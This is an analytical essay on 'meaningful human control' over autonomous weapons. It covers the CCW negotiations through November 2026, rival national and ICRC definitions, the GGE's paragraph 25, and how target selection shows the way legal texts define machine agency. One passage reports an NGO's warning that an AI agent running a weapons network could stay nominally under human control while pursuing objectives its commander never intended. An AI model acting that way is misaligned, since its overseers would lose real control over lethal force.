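# Meaningful human control in weapons law and what it shows about defining machine agency

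## The law of targeting and the talks on autonomous weapons

Meaningful human control is a standard for the use of autonomous weapon systems, which are, broadly, weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The British organisation Article 36 proposed the standard in 2013, meaning that people must keep real and not merely nominal control over attacks. Governments disagree about the exact wording of the definition of these weapons, how much human involvement the law already requires, and whether they need a new treaty to secure it.

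International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, including whom and what they may attack. Its rules on attack are older than autonomous weapons, and the people who drafted the rules assumed that a person would assess the situation and decide.

### How an attack proceeds

Armed forces treat an attack as a chain of steps. Someone finds a possible target, say through a drone's camera, identifies it as a tank rather than a tractor, decides whether to attack it and with what, strikes, and then assesses the damage, which may start the chain again. Doctrines divide the chain differently (the American version is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), but the order is much the same everywhere. Machines have long done some of these steps. Radars find aircraft, and guided missiles steer themselves to the object someone aimed them at. Lawyers worried little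 about either, since a person usually decided whether to strike after a target was found.

Three duties of IHL bear on the chain. Their fullest treaty statement is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined that protocol but accepts the core of the duties as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it turns out that the target is not military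 or that the harm would be excessive.

A commander's drone crew might report a warehouse where trucks are unloading what look like artillery shells. A warehouse is ordinarily a civilian object, but one full of ammunition is a military objective, so she has the crew watch for another hour to be sure. The bakery next door has a queue outside. She estimates that a large bomb at noon would kill about twenty people there, and that the shells would keep one battery firing for a couple of days. She judges the harm excessive. A smaller bomb at three in the morning would probably hurt no one in the bakery, so she approves that instead. Two minutes before the strike, a bus lets people off outside, and she cancels the attack.

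Another commander might have weighed the noon strike differently. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths the destruction of a given number of shells can justify, and a court would ask what a reasonable commander could have concluded from the information she had. The example shows that much of the law applies in the middle of the chain, and that some of it applies quite late.

With an autonomous weapon, the commander decides first, by activating a system with a target profile. The profile is the description, such as a radar signal or vehicle shape, that the system matches against sensor data before applying force. The system finds and identifies a particular object afterwards, perhaps hours later and with nobody watching. If a bus pulls up then, the commander cannot take it into account, because she has already made her last decision. Yet the duties still fall on her, since Additional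 Protocol I places the duty of precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people. Most of the debate stems from the question of whether she has weighed that particular strike or only a class of strikes.

### Who makes the rules

States make this law mainly by treaty, and on autonomous weapons they have worked mostly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each problem they have agreed on, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Associated Press observed in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that this made any deal likely to rest on a low common denominator.

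National defence ministries write the rules that their own forces follow from day to day. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, parties must also check whether each new weapon is legal before they use it. The organisation Article 36 is named after this provision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have charged with promoting IHL, takes part in the Geneva talks as an adviser. It submits papers and proposes wording but has no vote. Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding.

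### From the first directive to the report of September 2026

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which set the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Article 36 called for meaningful human control in 2013, and later that year the CCW parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the parties' Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, established the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE), which any party may attend.

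The group's first notable result was a set of eleven guiding principles in 2019. Delegates agreed that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They could agree on this fairly easily because the principles did not specify what a responsible human has to do.

After that the parties kept renewing the group's mandate, and the wording matters because the quarrel of November 2026 was largely about one verb. In December 2021 they told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reproduced in United Nations, 2022). In January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive and kept its standard of human judgment. That November the CCW parties gave the experts a more specific task, which was to formulate, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument,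 without prejudging its" nature (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument is any agreed text, from a treaty to a political declaration, so the experts were to draft the contents without deciding what kind of text they would go into.

They did so through a rolling text, a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, first put forward in 2024 and revised after each round. Delegates accepted paragraphs only provisionally. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the reservation that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any delegation could therefore reopen any paragraph, up to the last afternoon.

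The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory committee, and the discussion is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial, machine-made transcript. The elements he described were a characterisation of the weapons, an affirmation that IHL applies, a requirement of human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. The group recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

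Austria's delegate was less content, telling the same committee that the outcome fell well below expectations because a few delegations had brought "many partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute and important paragraphs were missing. Austria still wanted to negotiate a protocol based on what remained. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found the final text incomplete but sufficient for starting negotiations.

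*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of the treaty's parties. But the 76 had supported drafts from between May 2025 and the opening of the last session, before the late deletions. The researchers also counted 130 states in favour of some form of binding instrument. Support was thinner among the 26 states that spoke most in the formal debates of March 2026, where the researchers found only 13 in favour of a legal instrument, with 8 not supporting one and 5 undeclared.

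### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went into the autumn with a plan for a treaty. They wanted twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, circulated a slower plan, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. These details come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from Lex International, which advocates a treaty. The newsletter also reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. A majority of that size would not be enough to carry a decision in the Geneva talks.

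The conference opened on Monday 16 November and was due to close that Friday. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR, writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other participants continued in informal meetings to get around its veto. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

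Under that deal, the parties will "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under IHL, and the group of experts will report back in 2028. The parties neither committed to binding rules nor ruled them out. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), they left the question of legal force to the experts' recommendation.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how they arrived there. It is an advocate's account of closed meetings, and parts of it rest on what delegates said in the corridors, though its ending matches the agency reports. According to Løvold, at the start of the week a clear majority supported Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the operative words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with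 "consider and formulate" beside "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and during the night it was reduced to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

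In September, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law. The delegate wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. According to Stanciuc, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" in place of a binding protocol.

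Britain's position is less clear. Two EU diplomats told Politico that it had resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Britain's own delegate had said in September only that a new mandate should build on the group's results and command broad support, and did not mention legal force. China's delegate asked for a mutually acceptable mandate and did not mention legal force either.

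The states that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared going home with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, spoke of a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty, ABC News reported. The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

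The result looks like a small advance on the earlier mandates. The parties were elaborating "possible measures" in 2021 and formulating "elements of an instrument" from 2023, and now they are to elaborate the instrument itself. But the new mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 one, "elaborate", and Russia or the United States can again withhold consent from anything binding in 2028. States could produce a treaty sooner outside the CCW. They wrote the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way after failing to reach consensus within the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either ban.

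Whether they "negotiate" or "elaborate", the drafters of a rule on autonomous weapons must decide which attacks it covers. That depends on whether a person or a machine selected the target, which can't be determined from the wreckage, since a truck that a pilot picked out burns like one that matched a target profile. The rule must therefore say when a machine, and not a person, has done something, so anyone who writes one adopts a working theory of machine agency, probably without wanting to. Diplomats and military lawyers have already produced several such theories. The remaining questions are how well they apply to real weapons and whether they would help people define goal-directed AI, meaning systems whose behaviour is best explained by an outcome they tend to bring about across varying circumstances.

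## When a weapon counts as autonomous

Hardly anyone calls a cruise missile an autonomous weapon, although it can steer itself for a thousand kilometres to a building. Some writers do use the term for an anti-vehicle mine, which sits in the ground until something heavy rolls over it. The missile does far more by itself, but unlike the mine, it has a target that a person chose. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes autonomy as a spectrum that varies with the function in question. People stay involved at some point, even if they only build the weapon or deploy it.

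A legal rule needs a cut-off on that spectrum. Governments have proposed cut-offs so different that one arguably covers landmines while another may cover no existing weapon. As late as July 2026, Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Three definitions

The most widely used definition is functional, meaning it depends on which steps of an attack the machine can carry out unaided. Under US Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it is able to "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The January 2023 revision removed only the word "human" from this definition. Both versions expressly include weapons that a person supervises and can override. Christof Heyns adopted almost the same wording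 in his 2013 UN *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which describes weapons that select and engage targets "without further human intervention".

The ICRC's 2016 definition is also functional. It covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. It doesn't matter how the weapon flies, navigates or refuels, or whether it uses artificial intelligence. A report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) quotes this definition and concludes that it excludes "automatic" systems, which follow a preprogrammed process. The ICRC's wording gives little support for this exclusion, since many programmed machines search for targets and attack them without human intervention.

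Britain's Ministry of Defence long used a cognitive definition with a much higher threshold. Its 2011 and 2017 doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Airforce Technology explains that a machine following programmed rules to a predictable outcome counted only as automated. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the same publisher that the ministry had set the bar so high that the definition was effectively meaningless, because such weapons were unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever.

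Sharkey's complaint has held up better than his forecast. Software agents built on language models now accept a goal in ordinary words and work out the steps. One official could call that understanding and another could call it text prediction, and neither could prove the other wrong because the doctrine included no test for understanding. The problem with the British definition is more that nobody could tell when a machine had met it than that no machine could. British delegates no longer argue this way in Geneva. In August 2026, one told the GGE that the human, not the system, exercises judgment.

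China defines autonomous weapons narrowly, requiring more than the ability to act alone. Its April 2018 working paper for the GGE listed five characteristics. The weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control during the whole task, and cannot be stopped once it has started ("impossibility for termination"). It also kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it evolves by learning from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expect. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a weapon must meet all five criteria. China would ban such "unacceptable" systems outright, and the institute notes that this leaves room for autonomous technologies that people supervise.

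It is hard to imagine an army wanting a weapon with all five characteristics. Its own troops couldn't stop it, and it would attack them as readily as the enemy. It would also already be illegal, since IHL bans weapons that cannot distinguish between fighters and civilians. A state could therefore accept a ban on these terms without giving up anything it had planned to build. China does have a reason for wanting a limited scope. Its delegate told the GGE in August 2026 that a definition could be too narrow and leave loopholes, or too wide and hold back future technology. The delegate also said that the definition should exclude long-standing weapons that other treaties already regulate.

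### What the experts adopted

Paragraph 25 of the elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 is a functional definition with additions. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the Exeter international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the paragraph's wording. Such a system combines at least one weapon with technological components "operating together", and the combination "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must be able to do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being" who is operating it. Three subparagraphs follow. The most contested is (a), which covers cases where a person has chosen or described the target and raises questions about who selects it.

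The chair called paragraph 25 a working characterisation, though several delegates also spoke of a definition. Pakistan's delegate explained the difference on the morning of 31 August, according to an unofficial, machine-generated transcript (UN, 2026). A characterisation marks out the weapons under discussion without banning, permitting or requiring anything, so it need not be watertight.

To count as autonomous under the draft, a weapon must be able to identify, select and engage targets. Acheson reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, restored "identify" to the draft over the winter. Norway's delegate called requiring all three functions a big concession, since identification had earlier been an alternative to the other two, and a weapon that did only some of them could still count. France's delegate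 concluded that a system with autonomy in only part of the targeting process falls outside the definition.

South Africa wanted to go further and cover only weapons that can "positively" identify a target. Its delegate thought this would bring some certainty into the text and help with accountability. Norway replied that weapons should identify targets reliably, but that those that can't are even more worrying and should not be exempt for that reason. The same objection applies to the old British doctrine, because rules that cover only machines that are good at something exclude the machines that do it badly.

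### Capability and purpose

China, India and Israel wanted the wording to depend on what a weapon is designed to do. Israel's delegate argued that weapons treaties commonly define weapons by design because design best reflects intended use, which is crucial when a state reviews a weapon's legality. China's delegate proposed adding that these systems are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. India's delegate also preferred "designed to" but did not insist on it.

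The CCW has used this kind of definition before. Its protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to things or burn people. White phosphorus burns people severely, but armies buy most white phosphorus shells to make smoke, so several governments regard those shells as outside the protocol. India's delegate acknowledged the disputes over "primarily designed to" but maintained that "designed to" alone was different. In den Bosch was hesitant and said the older protocol was not the piece of CCW drafting he most admired.

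Norway's delegate objected that design intent is hard to prove. Engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, such as a blast, which soldiers then use for various purposes. On that view, hardly any weapons except perhaps anti-personnel ones are designed specifically to kill people, and the rules would cover only those. Switzerland's delegate warned that the phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. This seems to me the more damaging objection, or at least the more practical one, because the manufacturer usually states the purpose.

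Delegations went on to argue over whether to use "to" or "can". In a new draft that the chair presented later on 31 August, the components operated together "to" identify, select and engage a target. Britain wanted "can" back, and according to the UN (2026) transcript of 1 September, Germany, Norway, Canada, Belgium and Japan agreed. Israel and Greece preferred "to", which Israel thought tied the components more clearly to their functions. The final wording, "is capable of", is closer to "can".

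On 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch put his understanding of the paragraph on record in a formal session. According to the UN transcript, he said the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals to refer to primary function or design purpose but had not adopted them. No delegation disputed his statement before the meeting ended. But a chair's statement carries less weight than adopted text, and a state that still wants "designed to" can propose it again in the talks that run to 2028.

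Under paragraph 25, a machine can select a target without having a purpose. If a drone's software compares camera images with the shape of a tank and the drone dives at a match, the drone has selected that tank. A lawyer applying the paragraph does not have to decide whether the drone was trying to destroy the tank or what the manufacturer intended. An inspector could test whether the drone selects targets by putting it over a range with a dozen vehicles, leaving the controls alone, and seeing whether it strikes one.

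Capability is also hard to judge because it depends on how a weapon is configured. A gun with an automatic mode is capable of firing by itself even when its crew keeps it in manual. A drone that needs a person's confirmation this week may not need it after a software update. Paragraph 25 sets no limit on how much modification a system can require and still count as capable, and an inspector and a manufacturer would probably choose different limits.

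### Loss of life

The GGE's mandate covers lethal weapons, but the French and Austrian delegates pointed out that IHL has no category of lethality. Russia's delegate wanted the paragraph to require "causing death to a person", because it would otherwise cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure, which he thought were outside the mandate. The United States, India and Israel asked for the words "with lethal force". Norway's delegate answered that lethality is at most a capacity. If it were an effect, nobody could tell whether the rules covered a weapon until it had been used.

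Belgium's delegate worried about cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and would have accepted Switzerland's compromise wording, "with force". Japan's delegate accepted "with lethal force", reasoning that the paragraph as a whole would still cover weapons that do not kill.

According to In den Bosch, the adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", requires only that a weapon be able to kill. He said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The phrase seems to favour Russia because it describes an outcome, but his reading removes most of that advantage. Subparagraph (b) of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS supports his reading, because it keeps a weapon within the characterisation even if someone uses it only "to damage or destroy objects or to cause injury". An autonomous drone that blows up an empty radar station is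 therefore covered, because it could have killed a crew had one been there.

A drone that can only throw a net over other drones probably isn't covered, and Belgium's worry still applies to weapons of that kind. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. The new phrase reduces that scope only slightly, since most weapons that can destroy a truck can also kill its driver.

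The words about human intervention also need interpretation. In the December draft, the weapon acted without intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identification, selection and engagement. The adopted text doesn't tie intervention to those tasks. Someone always switches a weapon on, and if that counted as intervention, no weapon would be autonomous. The French and Italian delegates both took the phrase to concern what happens after activation, and the American definition works the same way. A weapon still falls within the paragraph if a sailor watches it with a hand near the stop button, because it is capable of carrying on without him.

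### Where the system ends

All of this assumes that people can tell what counts as "the system". Earlier drafts described the components as "functionally integrated", and delegations disliked the phrase for different reasons. Israel's delegate feared that it would cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely relies on. Russia's delegate wanted to be sure that the paragraph covered weapons whose parts are in separate places, with the sensors in one unit and the warhead in another. The American delegate wanted it to be clear that the system as a whole, and not each component, identifies and selects. India's delegate pointed out that many of the components are not weapons and have more civilian than military uses.

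The chair replaced the phrase with "operating together". Sari quotes him as saying on 31 August that the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently.

Sari doubts it. On his reading, a component was functionally integrated only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station was not part of the weapon even if it sent data to the battery. Components in a network of sensors, software and launchers can operate together much more loosely than that. One sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, and the unit that checks the target or fires at it may also change. Sari concludes in EJIL: Talk! that the combination that counts as the weapon is not fixed, and that a state cannot always determine it in advance.

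He adds that the word "capable" broadens the characterisation further, because a sensor might fall within it merely for being able to contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, and finds it unclear whether anyone intended it.

The exchanges of 1 September support him on the main point. Israel's delegate welcomed "operate together" because it eased her concern that the scope could be broad. South Africa's delegate welcomed it because it suited functions that a weapon performs as part of a broader set of systems. The two delegations accepted the same words for nearly opposite reasons, which weakens the view that the change altered nothing.

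The part about individual sensors is less convincing. Grammatically, "is capable" of identifying, selecting and engaging describes the combination, so a radar that only contributes is not an autonomous weapon by itself. It may still be part of one, which is enough to raise the question of whether a review is needed.

The old wording would not have settled the matter either. If three interchangeable radars feed a launcher, the launcher can still work when any one of them is removed. A test that asked of each radar separately whether it was necessary would therefore exclude all three from the weapon, even though the weapon needs at least one of them to find a target.

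### A mine, a ship's gun and a network

Applied to three actual or plausible weapons, the definitions give these results.

| Weapon | US and ICRC definitions | Older British doctrine | China's 2018 criteria | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Yes, on a literal reading | No | No | Unclear |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weapon fed by a changing network | Depends on the boundary | Probably not | No, if someone can shut it down | Depends on the boundary |

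TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) counts mines as autonomous weapons because they work independently once someone has armed them. The Pentagon evidently saw that mines could count as autonomous, because Directive 3000.09 expressly exempts them. Mines also come close to meeting China's criteria, but fall outside them because they don't learn. They are lethal, nobody controls them after the soldiers who laid them have left, many types can't be switched off, and simple ones will destroy an ambulance as readily as a tank.

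Under paragraph 25, the doubt is whether a mine identifies its target. A pressure plate reacts to weight, which hardly amounts to identifying a vehicle. Some mines, however, compare vibrations or magnetic fields with a stored signature, much as a drone does with camera images. Chile's delegate observed that the characterisation isn't limited to artificial intelligence, so simple electronics would not by themselves exclude a mine. China's delegate, discussing another part of the paragraph, warned against wording that would cover the kind of target-triggered weapons armies have had since the First World War.

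States could still exempt mines by name. Subparagraph (c) of the December draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Norway's delegate thought it wiser to start with a broad characterisation and narrow it later, since widening it would be harder.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies have used since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. It has an automatic mode because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. In that mode, it searches for objects, determines whether each is a threat, tracks it, fires, and checks whether it has hit. It easily meets the functional definitions of an autonomous weapon. Under the British doctrine, the gun is automated, not autonomous, because it follows rules about speed and direction. It isn't autonomous under China's definition either, because the crew can switch it off and it doesn't learn.

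The gun also shows the effect of defining weapons by capability rather than purpose. Its makers designed it to destroy missiles, but during a 1996 exercise a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing the practice target. Both of the crew ejected. Paragraph 25 covers the gun because it is capable of causing loss of life, whereas China's proposed wording, "designed to be used to kill people", would have excluded it. Norway's delegate knew that some states wanted to keep such guns outside the paragraph. He saw no problem in including them, because they raise no particular concern about human control and the characterisation imposes no duties.

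Suppose a brigade's network connects two drones and a ground radar to recognition software, which sends coordinates to the nearest launcher. On Monday, a drone finds a truck, the software classifies it as military, and an analyst confirms this before the launcher fires. On Tuesday, the drones are grounded and the radar finds a truck. The analyst's connection has failed, and the software proceeds without her confirmation.

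If the weapon is only the launcher, it was not autonomous on either day, because it just sent a missile to coordinates. The software isn't a weapon, so on this reading there was no autonomous weapon, even though no person chose the truck on Tuesday. Russia's insistence on covering distributed parts would close that gap. If the weapon is the whole network, it was autonomous on Tuesday. On a strict reading of "capable", it was also autonomous on Monday, because it could already have worked without the analyst. The American and ICRC definitions have the same problem, because they also begin with "a weapon system" and don't specify what that system includes.

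The British doctrine would not apply to software that only sorts images, but it might apply if the brigade gave an AI agent control of the network and ordered it to keep a bridge closed until dawn. INHR, a non-governmental organisation, raised such agents at the meeting of 31 August, warning that a system can remain nominally under human control while it pursues objectives in ways its commander never intended. Under paragraph 25, it would not matter whether the agent understood the order. A lawyer would still have to decide which drones, radars and launchers were part of the weapon that night, and whether the analyst, if her connection held, had chosen the truck as a target or only approved the agent's choice.

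## Who selects the target

A commander who orders a crew to destroy the tank on their screen has selected the target, no matter what steers the missile. If she instead orders them to send a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, she has only described the target, and the drone selects which tank to attack. Most proposed rules on autonomous weapons depend on distinguishing these two kinds of orders, but many real orders fall between them.

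### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense put the distinction into the glossary of Directive 3000.09. The 2012 glossary defined target selection as determining that "an individual target or a specific group of targets" is to be engaged. It called a weapon semi-autonomous if, once activated, it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a "human operator" has selected. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the 2023 wording, "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The revisers dropped "human" here and in the definition of autonomous weapons, but this makes little difference because they also defined an operator as a person.

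Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon could find, track and identify possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that an operator decided what to engage. Fire-and-forget missiles qualified if crews used tactics that made it likely that only the selected targets would be in the seeker's view when it switched on. Such a missile has no record of which target the crew chose, so the crew has to carry out its choice by firing when no other possible target is likely to be in view.

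The two categories overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only those that an operator has selected. A munition that can search for its own targets meets both definitions if its users plan to fire it only at targets they have selected. The glossary also leaves "specific target group" undefined. Presumably two tanks parked side by side count as a specific group and all the tanks in an army don't, but the Pentagon did not say where between them the limit is. The experts in Geneva later adopted a very similar phrase and had the same trouble with it.

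### A chain of choices

In a working paper, Sari examines what people do when they select a target and finds that NATO doctrine has no single moment of selection. The alliance's governing council first approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Intelligence staff find and describe candidates and check how good the sources are. Lawyers and commanders then consider whether each is a lawful target, and the force commander approves a ranked list. Just before firing, the crew that receives the list must still confirm that the object in front of them is the listed target. When a target turns up unexpectedly, a single cell may go through much the same steps quickly.

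On this account, even an autonomous weapon never does all the selecting, because people decide which kinds of object to attack and build the target profile. Sari thinks it unrealistic at present for a deployed weapon to carry out the whole targeting process. The weapon most often suggested as an exception is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a munition that a UN panel credited with a true "fire, forget and find" capability after its reported use in Libya in 2020. Even if the panel was right, he argues, its account does not establish that the munition carried out the earlier steps of developing and validating targets on board. At the other extreme, a weapon that flies to coordinates selects nothing. The weapons that matter legally fall between these extremes, with people choosing a category of object and the machine searching for members of it.

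Delegates obscured this by using "identify" in at least five senses. It could mean detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, writing the profile beforehand, or classifying the object as a military objective in law. As a result, the wording of the drafts kept changing. In 2019 the group used "identification, selection or engagement". By May 2025 In den Bosch had reduced this to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying, but by December the draft included "identify" again.

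Sari would have kept the shorter definition. If a weapon must perform three functions to count as autonomous, its maker can escape the definition by giving any one of them to a person, who might only approve whatever the machine proposes. The experts nevertheless kept all three functions. This probably matters less than he fears for the simplest weapons. If a munition strikes the first object that matches its profile, matching the object and selecting it are the same event, so the maker could not give one of those functions to a person without the other.

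### The two sentences of subparagraph 25(a)

The experts dealt with the division of labour between people and the weapon system in subparagraph 25(a). In the draft before them on 31 August, the first sentence provided that a system remains autonomous even if a person has programmed or otherwise settled "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excluded a system from the characterisation if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets" that it is to engage.

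The first sentence appeared in December 2025. Without it, a manufacturer could have argued that a person selects every target by writing the profile. The second sentence was added on 5 March 2026, after some delegations complained that the paragraph might now cover ordinary homing missiles. That sentence originally excluded a system when a person "chooses the specific target(s)". By June the verb had changed to "determines" and the exclusion extended to a "group of targets". In den Bosch suggested in August that "specific" be added before "group" as well.

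According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the morning of 31 August, the ICRC's representative feared that, even with that addition, a group could mean tanks in general. Pakistan's delegate said that, in practice, forces determine groups by their characteristics. If a group determined that way counted as specific, he said, the second sentence would undo the first, and the paragraph would not cover a munition sent over a wide area to pick its own targets from a broad profile.

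The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets", and Brazil, Switzerland, Norway and Austria also preferred that word order. But In den Bosch had deliberately avoided it, reasoning that if every member of the group had to be a specific target, mentioning the group would be superfluous.

The chair gave his own reading in his statement of 4 September. According to the UN transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they identified. A category "within which the system itself determines which objects" to engage falls under the first sentence, so the weapon still counts as autonomous. This gave Pakistan most of what it had asked for, though in the chair's statement rather than in the paragraph.

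Norway's delegate applied the draft wording, which was still under negotiation, to some examples. The UN transcript for the morning of 1 September records them. In the delegate's interpretation, an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out its members, because they are together in one place at one time. Three identified combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, so a weapon sent after all three would still be autonomous.

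### Three orders to a drone

Suppose a drone with one warhead is available at 14:00 and the order it receives is a description, D. The objects that satisfy D form a set, S.

The first order is to strike the tank that the operator has marked on her screen. D is "the object inside this box now", and S contains one tank, so the software has no choice of target, though it may lose the tank or miss it. The operator chose the tank before she released the drone.

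The second order is to strike a convoy that she saw ten minutes ago. D is "the six vehicles that were on the north road at 13:50". S contains only those six, even if other vehicles drive onto the road later. At 40 kilometres an hour the convoy could have gone nearly seven kilometres since then, so the drone must find it again and could mistake another column for it, but there is a right answer about which column she meant. The drone can hit only one vehicle, so it chooses among the six when it reaches them. On the chair's reading, the weapon is still outside the characterisation because a person determined the group.

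The third order is to strike any T-72, a common Soviet-designed tank, within an area of 20 square kilometres during the next 30 minutes. If the drone's camera covers half a square kilometre at a time and spends 45 seconds on each patch, the drone can search all forty patches once in that time. Three T-72s are in the area at 14:00. One leaves at 14:08 and two more arrive at 14:20, so five tanks satisfy D at some point. At 14:26 the drone strikes one of the late arrivals. If it had searched the patches in a different sequence, it might have struck a different tank at 14:05.

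| Order | Members of S | What the person settles | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank in the box | 1 | Which tank | Only the final approach |
| The convoy seen at 13:50 | 6, fixed when she saw it | Which convoy | Which column is the convoy, and which vehicle to hit |
| Any T-72 in 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes | 3 at launch, 5 over the half hour | Type, area and period | Which tank, and when |

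Under the third order, the drone selects the tank after launch. The commander cannot have chosen the tank it destroyed, because that tank was somewhere else when she made her last decision.

A better way to classify an order than counting the members of S is to ask whether hitting a different object of the same kind would be a mistake. The drone fails to carry out the first order if it hits an identical tank parked beside the one in the box, whereas hitting any T-72 in the area satisfies the third. Counting is not enough because only one T-72 might happen to be in the area all afternoon. S would then have a single member, but the commander still would not have picked that tank and might not have known it was there.

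This is the difference between intending a particular thing and intending anything that fits a description. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated it in 1956 with a man who wants a sloop. He may want a particular boat, or he may want only "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Subparagraph 25(a) does not mention intention, so this comparison is an analysis of how the test works, not something the delegates agreed. The distinction explains why the second sentence excludes the convoy. The commander intended to attack those particular vehicles, and the drone determined only the order in which it attacked them.

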